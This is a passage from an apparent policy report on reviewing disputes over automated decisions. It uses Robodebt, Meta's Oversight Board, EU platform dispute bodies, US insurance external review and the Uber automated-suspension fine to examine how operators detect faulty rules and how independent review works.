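If all 500 rules had the same number of disputes and the same normal rate, the chance of any false alarm in a quarter would be only about 3% with the alarm set at 27 reversals. But this alarm would also miss more real faults. A rule whose reversal rate had doubled to 16% would reach 21 reversals in about four quarters out of five, but would reach 27 in fewer than one in three. The agency can therefore use both thresholds. When a rule reaches 21 reversals, an analyst spends an hour or two reading the reversed cases to see if they have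 anything in common, and if it reaches 27, the rule's owners have to open a review.

The calculation assumes that the disputes are independent. If a charity helps 20 people with the same problem to complain in one week, or a new specialist reverses twice as many decisions as her colleagues, the number can jump even though the rule hasn't changed. The analyst should check for both explanations before concluding that the rule is at fault.

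Counting reversals does little to reveal a bad policy that reviewers must apply. Leila, an invented claimant, came home after fourteen weeks because a strike had cancelled her flight. If the thirteen-week limit has no exceptions, the specialist must confirm that her benefit ended. Three hundred cases like hers would produce a reversal rate of zero. Reviewers therefore need a way to record that a decision was correct under the rule but the rule looks wrong, and the agency should count those cases separately.

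### One good argument can be enough

Ruth's argument that a booking doesn't prove travel applies to everyone in the data match. If she is right, the agency gains nothing by waiting for 26 more people to make the same argument. Some rules will never produce a cluster, because they affect only a dozen people a year or because the people they affect rarely complain.

The policy team can decide which arguments deserve a full review by asking whether accepting them would change the outcome for other people too. Ruth's clinic letters help only her, but accepting her point about bookings would affect others, as would accepting a plausible claim that the rule breaks the law. If the rule's owners decline to examine such an argument, they should give written reasons to somebody senior who doesn't work for them.

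### Robodebt

Australia's welfare authorities received an argument of this kind in March 2017 and rejected its implications for more than two and a half years. Their Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, used tax records to look for benefit overpayments. The records often covered a whole year, while benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the software divided the income evenly between fortnights.

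Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year gave A$500 for every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. She then had to prove she hadn't. If she didn't reply, or the department didn't accept her explanation, it demanded repayment and added a 10% fee.

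*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) draws on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) to describe what happened when people appealed. Kyrou, a judge, treats the two departments that ran the scheme as one. In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law.

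Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the 431 decisions in March 2017. He held that averaged tax data couldn't prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had invited the department to the hearing and put specific legal questions to it. The department didn't attend, and it left two of the questions unanswered in its written submissions.

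Carney's decision removed only the debt he was reviewing. The department's lawyers examined adverse decisions to see whether they could appeal, and concluded that the tribunal had made no error of law. That should have alarmed the department, because it implied that the department was wrong. But the department accepted each defeat and kept averaging other people's income, on the basis that some tribunal members still allowed it. In later cases, it also failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's decision.

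This was possible because the tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions. An appeal to the second tier would probably have led to a published decision. In May 2018 a recommendation against appealing included the warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

The head of the department also didn't hear about the adverse tribunal decisions, despite having a legal duty to take account of relevant ones. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising significant ones with senior staff.

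When tribunal members took a position on averaging, they questioned it in 431 decisions and accepted it in 114, an adverse rate of 79%. An official looking only at totals might have missed this warning. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government later put the number of victims at more than 500,000, so there was fewer than one adverse decision for every thousand people. Even the 79% rate is only a warning, because the share of decisions on each side doesn't determine whether averaging was lawful.

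In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging (the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme), including debts raised against people who had never complained.

The Royal Commission recommended systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-tier social security decisions that raise important questions of law or policy. The new tribunal opened in October 2024, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. Kyrou is confident that the new arrangements together would stop another Robodebt. He concedes an agency could still avoid a ruling by settling with the person who brought the case, although the president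 could still alert ministers.

Quiet settlements are a risk inside an operator too. If the agency pays Ruth as a "goodwill gesture" and records no reversal, the count falls from 27 to 26. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on the share of decisions that the tribunal overturns, on settlements and withdrawals, and on themes in the cases. It found that most of the four Australian agencies it examined had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions after tribunal cases. JUSTICE and AJC likewise found that Britain's benefits department had no apparent process for learning why appeals so often succeeded.

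### When the reviewer can only recommend

Meta's Oversight Board does the same job that the Australian tribunal's first tier did, but in public. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. It can also recommend rule changes, which Meta may refuse but has promised to respond to publicly within 60 days.

One Oversight Board case is nearly a textbook example of a missed cluster. In September 2020 a Colombian user posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. A human reviewer later added the image by mistake to a bank of banned pictures, and in January 2022 Meta's software removed the post because it matched. The software also removed other people's copies. The Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them, about 210, had won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

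The Board recommended that Meta re-examine a banned image when appeals against it succeed at a high rate, set time limits for removing mistakes, and publish error rates for each content policy. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company agreed to carry out the first recommendation in part. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if a large enough share of appeals succeed. It promised to keep working towards time-limit standards for every bank. It declined to publish the error rates in the form requested, arguing that a later step may correct a mistake caused by one bank. That is a fair point about total error, but in this case 215 people had to appeal before a later step corrected the mistake.

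Meta was slow to apply the lesson elsewhere. By August 2025 the Board was asking for a similar alarm for a list of banned symbols, and a year later Meta still listed the request as "assessing feasibility".

The overall record depends on what counts as success. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed 74% of 317 recommendations. That figure combines very different results. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 43 policy recommendations, of which 6 were complete, 34 in progress and 3 long-term. Of 30 enforcement recommendations, 7 were complete. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by then, so the appendix covers only some of them and doesn't give an overall completion rate.

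Meta can also mark a recommendation "complete" after doing less than the Board asked. The Board wanted researchers who had used an old data tool to get access to its replacement within three weeks, and it asked Meta to prove this with a list of those researchers and their waiting times. Meta improved the application process, refused to share the list on privacy grounds and marked the recommendation complete.

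Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the Board has admitted to "frustrations" in its first five years. Still, anyone can read the Board's requests and Meta's replies, while Robodebt's victims couldn't read the tribunal's decisions. An operator that sends a rule to its own policy team could likewise reply publicly and by a deadline. It should also let the person who raised the problem, or an outside reviewer, decide what counts as fixing it.

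### From a cluster to a new rule

Suppose Ruth's agency investigates its 27 reversals. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Group the cases.** Eighteen of the 27 involve one airline, which in February stopped marking passengers who failed to board. The other nine have various causes, and nine is an ordinary number for a quarter.
2. **Pause the rule if the harm is serious.** The agency stops ending payments because of that airline's bookings.
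3. **Decide the pending disputes.** Specialists decide the 35 open cases that involve the airline, using whatever evidence each claimant has.
4. **Change the rule.** The agency requires a boarding record before it stops a payment. It first tries this on old cases, including undisputed ones, to see how many wrong stops it prevents and how many real absences it misses.
5. **Reopen past cases.** The agency finds 1,100 people whose payments it stopped because of that airline's bookings since February, only 60 of whom have complained.

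A pause should be as narrow as the fault allows. Meta's circuit breaker suspends a doubtful entry without switching off the whole bank, which may also contain images of child abuse. An agency that can't isolate the fault can let the software keep flagging cases but have a person check each one before any payment stops. If that is impossible, the agency has to weigh the harm the rule would wrongly do to people during the investigation against the money or safety it would lose by pausing the rule.

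### Keeping individual disputes moving

Another Australian case shows how a pause can hurt the people it is meant to help. For decades, when a payslip overlapped two benefit fortnights, the agency now called Services Australia often spread the income evenly across the days the payslip covered. This practice, called income apportionment, at least used evidence of real earnings, but the law before December 2020 generally didn't allow it. According to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), the practice may have affected 5.5 million debts belonging to about 3 million people.

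In 2021 Services Australia stopped raising debts that might be affected and stopped reviewing existing ones, but it didn't pause recovery until October 2023. For about two years, someone could be repaying a debt that the agency wouldn't review. It would have been better to pause recovery first and keep reviewing debts. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the agency not recover a debt during a dispute unless the law expressly allowed it.

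By 2025 the agency had paused the recovery of 148,000 debts, along with 16,000 reviews and 6,000 requests for explanations. People told the agency that the unresolved debts affected job opportunities and loan applications. The department calculated that if each of about 160,000 pauses reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5%, the harm would be worth A$196 million a year. The 0.5% is an assumption, but the calculation is useful because it estimates the cost of waiting, which operators usually leave out of their budgets.

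Services Australia let people ask for their own review to go ahead under its current method if they accepted that the courts might later change the result (Services Australia's *Addressing income apportionment*). In 2025 the department described this as an option for people with compelling personal reasons. It would be fairer to make going ahead the default and let people choose to wait.

Waiting for the courts would have taken years. Matthew Chaplin received a debt notice in 2019 for retail work he had done as a student in 2014–15. His challenge became the test case for everyone else, and the High Court dismissed his final appeal in June 2026.

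Most disputes, like Ruth's, don't need to wait for a decision on the rule. Leila's case is harder because she really was abroad for fourteen weeks, and only an exception to the limit would help her. The agency should give her a date for the policy decision and pay her in the meantime if it has the power. It also has to tell her at the start whether she must repay the money if the limit is kept, because otherwise she may spend it without knowing she might have to pay it back.

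### Reopening past cases

The agency in the example should find past cases by searching for everyone affected by the faulty file. Searching only the complaints would find 60 people and miss 1,040. Reviewers rejected some of those 60 people's disputes before anyone knew about the airline's mistake, and those people need a new decision too.

The agency can decide each case again because only 1,100 people are affected and the boarding records are good. Services Australia had 5.5 million affected debts, which were 19 years old on average, and staff would have had to examine each one by hand. Even at an hour per debt, that would have kept about 3,400 people busy for a year.

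The department first looked at a sample of 970 debts. About 63% were actually affected, and recalculating typically changed the amount by less than A$100. About a third of the recalculated debts went up. In more than 90% of cases the person would still have owed something. The department used these results to compare its options:

- Cancelling and refunding everything would have been simpler than recalculating, but would have covered up to A$4.4 billion, including many genuine overpayments.
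- Recalculating every debt would have applied the law correctly, but would have taken years and left some people owing more.
- Making the old method lawful retrospectively would have settled the debts at once, but offered nothing to people who had overpaid.
- Combining that change with a payment scheme would give people some compensation without a recalculation.

The government chose the last option. It now offers up to A$600 for each eligible debt (Lye, 2026, *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*). For a typical debt the maximum is more than the error was worth, though it may be too little for someone with an unusually large one. The legal change is harder to defend. The government broke its own rule and then had Parliament rewrite it, and an operator that can change the rules for past cases has less reason to follow them.

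The scheme also requires people to apply, and more than half of the potentially affected debts belong to people who no longer receive benefits. Many may not know they were affected. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) calls on the government to contact them directly. Robodebt debts were removed without requiring a complaint, which suited people who didn't know anything was wrong. This approach made more sense for Robodebt because averaged tax data was such poor evidence of overpayment.

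Ruth's agency should pay automatically when the boarding records show that someone didn't fly, and write to the others with a simple way to reply. It should also promise that reopening a case won't leave anybody worse off. The promise will let a few people keep money they weren't entitled to, but without it, someone who never complained could get a letter about the agency's mistake and end up with a bill.

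## Review by an independent body

If the agency's specialist reads Ruth Keller's clinic letters and the agency still insists that she left the country, she needs a reviewer the agency doesn't control. Outside review usually takes longer and costs more than review by a specialist, so it matters which disputes go to an outside reviewer and how much power that reviewer has.

### When a dispute should leave the operator

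The clearest reason for independent review is a conflict of interest. Every operator has some interest in being right, so if that were enough, every dispute would need outside review. The conflict becomes serious when a fair answer to one person would cost the operator far more than that person's claim. If Ruth's agency accepts that a booking doesn't prove travel, it may have to reopen 1,100 other cases, which gives a reviewer on its payroll a reason to confirm the decision.

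Internal review can also be exhausted, once a specialist has considered everything the person sent, or take too long. Delay is harder to deal with, because if an operator must finish its own review before the person can go to an independent body, it can block independent review by never finishing. There should be a deadline after which the person can go to the independent body without waiting for the operator's answer.

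In other disputes, the stakes are high and competent people differ on the right decision. Two surgeons may honestly disagree about whether a patient needs a back operation, and the insurer saves money if it believes the one who says no. The earlier cost comparison showed that outside review is rarely worth the expense for small disputes.

The law may also give people a right to independent review, whatever the operator thinks of their case. British benefit claimants can go to a tribunal, but they normally have to try the agency first. Most Americans with private health insurance can ask for an outside medical review, but they usually have to finish the insurer's own appeal first, unless the case is urgent or the insurer has broken the appeal rules. Social media users in the EU can take a dispute to a certified body of their choice without first using the platform's complaint system.

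An outside reviewer of individual cases often can't help someone who thinks the rule itself is wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, a social media dispute body certified in Ireland, decides whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. Leila, who came home after fourteen weeks because of a strike, would probably lose before a similar body for benefits too.

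### What makes a reviewer independent

To judge whether a reviewer is independent, it helps to ask who pays it, who chooses it, what evidence it can get and whether the operator has to obey it.

Operators pay for many outside reviewers because few people with a dispute could afford to. This creates a risk that payment will depend on the result. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires dispute bodies to be financially independent of platforms and users, and it forbids them to pay their reviewers according to the outcome. They must also publish fair rules of procedure and report every year to the national regulator that certified them (see the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The regulator can withdraw the certificate if a body stops meeting the conditions.

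Appeals Centre Europe is a non-profit with no shareholders, and the fee it charges platforms for each decision is supposed to cover only its costs. However, it started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, according to its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*. The trust administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Since most of the Centre's disputes are about Meta's platforms, people may reasonably wonder whether it is lenient with the company.

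The body's results don't suggest that it favors its donor. When it reviewed posts that platforms had refused to remove, it disagreed with Instagram 71% of the time, TikTok 63%, Facebook 55% and YouTube 53%. This is weak evidence because the platforms' cases differed, but a body whose donor creates a possible conflict of interest should publish such comparisons.

Whoever chooses the reviewer can influence its decisions. A reviewer that the operator picks may lose work if it rules against the operator too often. EU users can pick any certified body that covers their language and type of dispute, which creates pressure to favor users, because a body known for agreeing with platforms would attract few of them. Assigning disputes at random among qualified bodies would remove both pressures, but users could no longer choose a body they trust.

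A reviewer can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta for funding, but its decisions on individual posts bind the company. The Article 21 bodies' funding is better protected from platforms' influence, but they can't make a platform send evidence or carry out a decision. Britain's benefits tribunal does well on all four tests, but its decisions take much longer.

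### Europe's dispute bodies for online platforms

Eleven certified bodies now take disputes under Article 21, and all are free for users. They handle complaints about posts a platform removed, accounts it suspended, and other people's posts it refused to take down.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Most of the others either fell outside its scope, which excludes issues such as hacked accounts and copyright, or lacked the information it needed. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In the 2,907 cases where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

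That 59% mostly reflects cases brought by people who wanted someone else's post taken down. They brought more than 2,100 of the reviewed cases and won 63% of them. People who wanted their own post restored won 52% of nearly 600 cases. People with suspended accounts won 35% of fewer than 150 cases, and those cases may not resemble the thousands in which the platform sent nothing.

The Centre looked faster in its first report, which gave an average of 19 days for disputes received in August 2025, down from 115 for those received the previous December. But the report included only decisions made by the end of August, so the 19-day average probably leaves out the slower August disputes, which were still open.

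Independent bodies review far fewer cases than platforms' own complaint systems. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, users contested 165 million moderation decisions inside the platforms, which reversed about 30%. Over the same period, independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases involving major platforms, or roughly one for every 90,000 internal complaints. Correcting one internal answer in a hundred would therefore help far more people than these bodies can reach directly.

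### Winning by default

Suppose Nadia, a baker in Lyon, gets most of her orders through Instagram. Meta suspends her account over a photo that it says breaks its rules, and she sends the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, which asks Meta for the photo. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make what it calls a default decision, ruling for the user without having seen the evidence.

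There were 7,378 default decisions, 72% of the total. Of all decisions, users won 88% if defaults count as wins, but only 17% were wins made after someone had looked at the content.

The share of defaults depends largely on whether the Centre can see the content without the platform's help. The Centre can often use the user's link if a post is still online, and about a third of those decisions were defaults. The share rose to about two-thirds for posts that platforms had removed and to nearly all decisions on suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

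Nadia may therefore wait two months, win, and find her account still closed, because the decision doesn't bind Meta. The independent body also can't confirm that her photo followed the rules, because nobody outside Meta has seen it, so its decision would do little to help her persuade Meta or a judge.

Default decisions also give platforms an incentive to withhold evidence. Meta risks a reasoned finding that it made a mistake if it sends the photo, whereas sending nothing leads to a procedural decision that is easier to dismiss. The Centre charges for each dispute it decides, so Meta may owe the same fee either way.

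Some of the evidence is missing because platforms have trouble finding it, not because they choose to withhold it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. Meta gives users a reference number that often lets it find the post automatically. TikTok had no such number when the Centre's first report came out, so staff had to search by hand. The Centre took an average of 118 days to decide TikTok disputes and 57 to decide Facebook disputes. But a platform that can't find the post that led it to close someone's account also can't properly check its own decision.

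### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, measures what happens after its decisions. In 2025 it received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible. It found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those that included a substantive legal review. User Rights also lacks evidence in some cases. Where platforms should have supplied content they had restricted, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant.

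One of the two ways User Rights measures its effectiveness is by how often the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights recommended. The rate was 64.9% overall, close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. It includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change.

The other measure is how often complainants get what they asked for, which matters more to someone like Nadia. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. User Rights staff wrote the analysis with a company that sells moderation software, so both have an interest in a larger role for outside review. The gap between TikTok and Meta is still too wide to dismiss, although different kinds of disputes could explain part of it.

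Appeals Centre Europe's first report shows a smaller gap. By August 2025, Meta had carried out around 100 decisions, about half of those against it that it had replied to, and TikTok had carried out 10 out of 20. These figures leave out every decision that the platforms ignored, so a platform that replied only when it agreed would have a rate of 100%.

More recent results are worse. In more than 1,000 disputes brought by three organisations that monitor hate speech, the Centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up. The organisations won 68% of these disputes, but the Centre knows of only a handful in which the platform then acted. Most of the posts in one organisation's dataset were in Slovak and had escaped the platforms' automated filters or received no assessment. A platform that read those decisions together could find a fault in its Slovak moderation, even if it rejected some of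 them.

Filing a dispute with an independent body can help even before the body rules, because the platform receives the user's explanation at the start and may correct its mistake. This happened in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, with the share above half at one platform and only about 2% at another. Fixing errors this way takes little work, but if an operator reconsiders only when a user takes the dispute to an outside body, users who don't are left with wrong decisions.

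The dispute bodies have complained, and so has HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse. It filed its own reports, complaints and disputes between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, by outside researchers, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but needs clearer law and better cooperation. Meta has since averted a threatened fine by promising to make posts easier to report, but Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved.

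### Outside review in US health insurance

Under US federal rules for private health plans, an insurer must cover a treatment if an external reviewer approves it. A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer has four months to request external review if the refusal involved medical judgment. The insurer then has five business days to send its file to an independent review organisation. The reviewer considers the case afresh and normally decides within 45 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent.

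These rules also let the reviewer end the review and reverse the refusal if the insurer doesn't send its documents on time. This is also a default decision, but it binds the insurer, so the insurer has a good reason to send them.

In Medicare Advantage, if a patient appeals and the insurer upholds any part of its refusal, the insurer must send the case to an outside reviewer without another request from the patient. A missed deadline counts as a refusal, so the insurer must send those cases too. Medicare chooses and pays the reviewer. If the reviewer approves a treatment, the insurer must authorise it within 72 hours or provide it within 14 days. The patient can take the case to the next level of appeal, but the insurer can't.

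| | EU dispute bodies for platforms | External review of private US health plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a case gets there | The user asks | The patient asks, usually after an internal appeal | Automatically, once the insurer upholds a refusal on appeal |
| Who picks the reviewer | The user | Usually a regulator or a rotation | Medicare |
| Who pays | The platform | Mostly the insurer or the state | Medicare |
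| If the operator misses its deadline | The user can win by default, but the decision is advisory | The reviewer may reverse the refusal | The case goes to the reviewer |
| Does the decision bind the operator? | No | Yes | Yes |

The rotation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds for some employers' plans, because the plan contracts with the organisations that take turns. They can't receive a bonus for supporting refusals, but the plan might not renew its contract with an organisation that often rules against it.

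Automatic forwarding helps only people who have already appealed once, which few Medicare Advantage patients do. On KFF's figures for 2024, patients did not appeal 885 of every 1,000 refusals. Insurers reversed most of the other 115 themselves, at least in part, before any outside reviewer saw them. About 22 would go to an outside reviewer in full, along with the refused parts of any partial reversals.

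People appeal even less often in the federal marketplace, where fewer than 660 of every 100,000 refusals lead to an unsuccessful appeal. Some patients who lose their appeal have no right to external review because their dispute doesn't involve medical judgment, and the others must make another request to get one.

### Setting the terms of outside review

Automatic forwarding to an independent body suits disputes over essentials such as medical care or a disability benefit, because people who are ill or short of money may not manage a second appeal. It costs more than review on request, since the reviewer also receives cases from people who would have accepted the first answer. For a suspended account or a bicycle fee, a clear link to the body is probably enough.

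However, that link has to be visible. According to the Centre's first report, when TikTok refused to remove a post, its appeals process mentioned dispute bodies in small grey text at the bottom of the screen. TikTok later said it expected to make changes by the end of 2025, but it didn't answer when the bodies asked about these changes in December of that year.

The European Commission's original plan for the Digital Services Act drew on an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec on fees for outside review. They found that outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate when complainants paid a significant fee, which the platform refunded if they won. The final law made the user's fee optional and nominal. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, explain that competition between review bodies then drove the fee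 to zero, since users can choose a body that doesn't charge one. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of five euros but never charged it, and Hungary dropped its fee of about ten euros in March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues, drawing on their work with a partnership of online platforms, argue that the system now rewards the number of disputes over their quality. The same partnership has warned of abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The incentive is real, because the bodies earn more when they decide more disputes. But people lose only 41% of the disputes that the Centre reviews, so most of these cases are not hopeless.

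A more serious problem is that platforms pay for a review whether their decision was right or wrong. They can save money by making fewer mistakes or by making outside review harder to find, and hiding the link is cheaper. A small refundable fee might deter careless complaints, but it would not change this incentive. A better design would charge platforms a modest fixed contribution based on their size, plus a higher fee for each decision they lose after a proper review.

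The EU made independent bodies' decisions advisory partly because critics feared that binding ones would turn private companies into courts. The experiment tested decisions that bound the platform, so its results don't show that advisory review improves accuracy. US external review partly addresses the critics' concern, since a decision can bind an insurer while leaving the courts available in some cases. If decisions have to stay advisory, operators should at least have a deadline to carry out each one or give the person specific reasons for refusing.

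**What happens if the operator withholds evidence.** A binding default works fairly well for insurance, where a mistake mainly means that an insurer pays for a treatment it didn't have to cover. On social media, it could harm other people. In about 1,100 of the Centre's default decisions, users wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. If those decisions had been binding, platforms would have had to delete the posts even though no outside reviewer had read them.

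For disputes like Nadia's, the law could require the platform to restore the account if the platform sends no evidence by the deadline, unless it shows the reviewer a specific danger to others. A few people who deserved their suspensions would get their accounts back, but the platform could prevent that by sending its evidence on time. When a user wants another person's post removed, the reviewer should decide by viewing the post through its link where possible, and shouldn't order removal without seeing it.

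### Privacy and scope

Platforms say that privacy law limits what they can share. CCIA, a technology trade group, argues in *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the duty to engage "in good faith" doesn't specify what evidence platforms owe, and that platforms must also protect users' data and their own security. YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content before September 2025. A spokesperson said that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube and the Centre later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube began sending content, so a contract could solve at least part of the problem.

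The objection is weak when Nadia asks a reviewer to look at her own photo, but stronger when the reviewer needs other people's words to understand a comment. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), from the dispute bodies' association ODS Network, says that a reviewer may need the whole thread and the video that started it. The people who wrote the rest of the thread haven't asked for a review, and some may have since deleted their comments.

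The network argues that the GDPR permits this sharing because the Digital Services Act requires it, or because the bodies have a legitimate interest in the evidence. It promises to collect as little personal data as possible. Platforms still want official confirmation, and DOT Europe, another industry group, complained that European privacy guidelines on the Act didn't cover such sharing. In the meantime, a platform could hide the other users' names and let the reviewer read the thread without keeping a copy.

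The argument about scope is over the wording of the Act, which lets people dispute decisions that "the information provided by the recipients" is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Platforms have refused to take part in thousands of disputes, saying they acted on the user's behaviour and not on information. They are sometimes right, and the network accepts that the bodies can't review a suspension for spreading malware, logging in from a blocked device or running fake accounts to inflate engagement, if the accounts shared no prohibited content.

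But some platforms also count repeated violations as behaviour. Suppose Meta had suspended Nadia after three photos instead of one. Each strike would still depend on whether a photo broke the rules, so if a reviewer can examine one photo, it makes little sense to refuse to review three. Impersonation is harder to classify. The network points out that people usually impersonate someone through a name, a picture and posts, which are all information, but a reviewer might also need identity documents to decide who is real.

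The network wants platforms to support each refusal with evidence from the case. It quotes a refusal that cites "account integrity and authenticity policies" without naming a post or a rule, and says that Meta has no single policy by that name. A platform may have a good reason not to tell users exactly how it detects fake accounts, since some would use that to avoid detection, but it can give the details to the reviewer in confidence. If they show that someone used Nadia's account to spread malware, the reviewer can close the dispute and tell her that the suspension had nothing to do with her photo.

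## Taking a dispute to a regulator

When a platform ignores a dispute body's request for Nadia's photo, the body has to rule without seeing it. A data protection authority can demand the photo, along with the records of how the software processed it and the instructions the platform gave its staff. Under the GDPR, the authority can fine a company that refuses.

The authority can also examine the whole system. If software closes accounts and nobody checks its decisions, the authority can order the platform to change the process, ban the process until it is changed, and impose a penalty for past violations. The platform's own staff could change the process only if their employer agreed.

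But Nadia mainly wants her account back, and a regulator is usually a poor place to get it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) won't take complaints that are only about customer service, and gives being locked out of an online account as an example. The wording of a complaint therefore matters, because "I'm locked out" sounds like a customer service problem, while "software closed my account and nobody will review it" describes a possible breach of the rules on automated decisions. Even when the ICO thinks an organisation has broken data protection law, it can't award compensation, according to its *Outcomes of complaints*.

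A tribunal or an ombudsman normally tries to settle one person's dispute, whereas a regulator starts with the operator's legal duties and can close a complaint without deciding whether the person should have kept her benefit. A body's name doesn't always show what powers it has. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can examine how a whole agency works but can only recommend changes, while Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank to compensate a customer. Before choosing a body, a person should find out whether it can decide her own case and whether the operator must follow its decision.

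### The Uber fine

A complaint by 171 French drivers led to Uber's €824,990,000 fine. They complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers seek their data from Uber, dates the complaint to 2019 in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates it to 2020, with additions to the complaint in 2021.

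Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the case under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which gives one national authority the lead when a company operates across the EU. CNIL helped analyse the evidence and examine the draft decision. The Dutch authority dealt first with other matters in the complaint, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

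The third decision, announced on August 21, 2026, concerned the automated suspensions and closures between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if, for example, they appeared to have taken detours to inflate fares. The authority found that no person took part in deciding any of the suspensions or closures, including the permanent closures over low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, records that no court has made a final decision on Uber's appeal.

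Uber disputes part of this account, saying that it never automated permanent closures and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company says it dropped these "historic policies" years ago. Checking whether a person approved a closure requires Uber's internal records, which a regulator can demand but a driver would struggle to get.

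Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out four of the five years and every suspension for suspected fraud, and the authority hasn't published a total. But Uber is right that the fine doesn't measure the drivers' losses, because the authority based it on the company's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum was 4% of turnover, or €1.78 billion, and Rijo (2026) calculated in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine came to about 1.85%.

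### What a driver would have got

Suppose Uber's software closed the account of a driver in Lille in March 2019. He would have waited seven years and five months for the fine. It wouldn't compensate him for the work he lost, and a finding that the closure was unlawful would be of little use if he had long since found another job.

Karim would have to seek compensation separately. The drivers' lawyer, Jerome Giusti, said they were considering a group action (Euronews, 2024), and PersonalData.IO was still preparing one in August 2026. The drivers who took Uber to court in Amsterdam didn't have to wait for the regulator. Their case wasn't quick either, but they won their appeal in April 2023, more than three years before the fine.

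The complaint may have helped other drivers more, since Uber changed its practice, but it isn't clear that the regulator caused the change. The violations ended about four years before the fine, and lawsuits or Uber's own business reasons may have contributed.

Karim should therefore have asked Uber for a human review, and gone to court if necessary, while the regulator investigated. Data that he obtains for his own case can support the complaint, and the regulator's findings may help him prove a later claim. But if he waits for those findings before suing, he may miss the deadline. An operator can state in its routing rule that a referral to a regulator never closes or pauses the person's own dispute.

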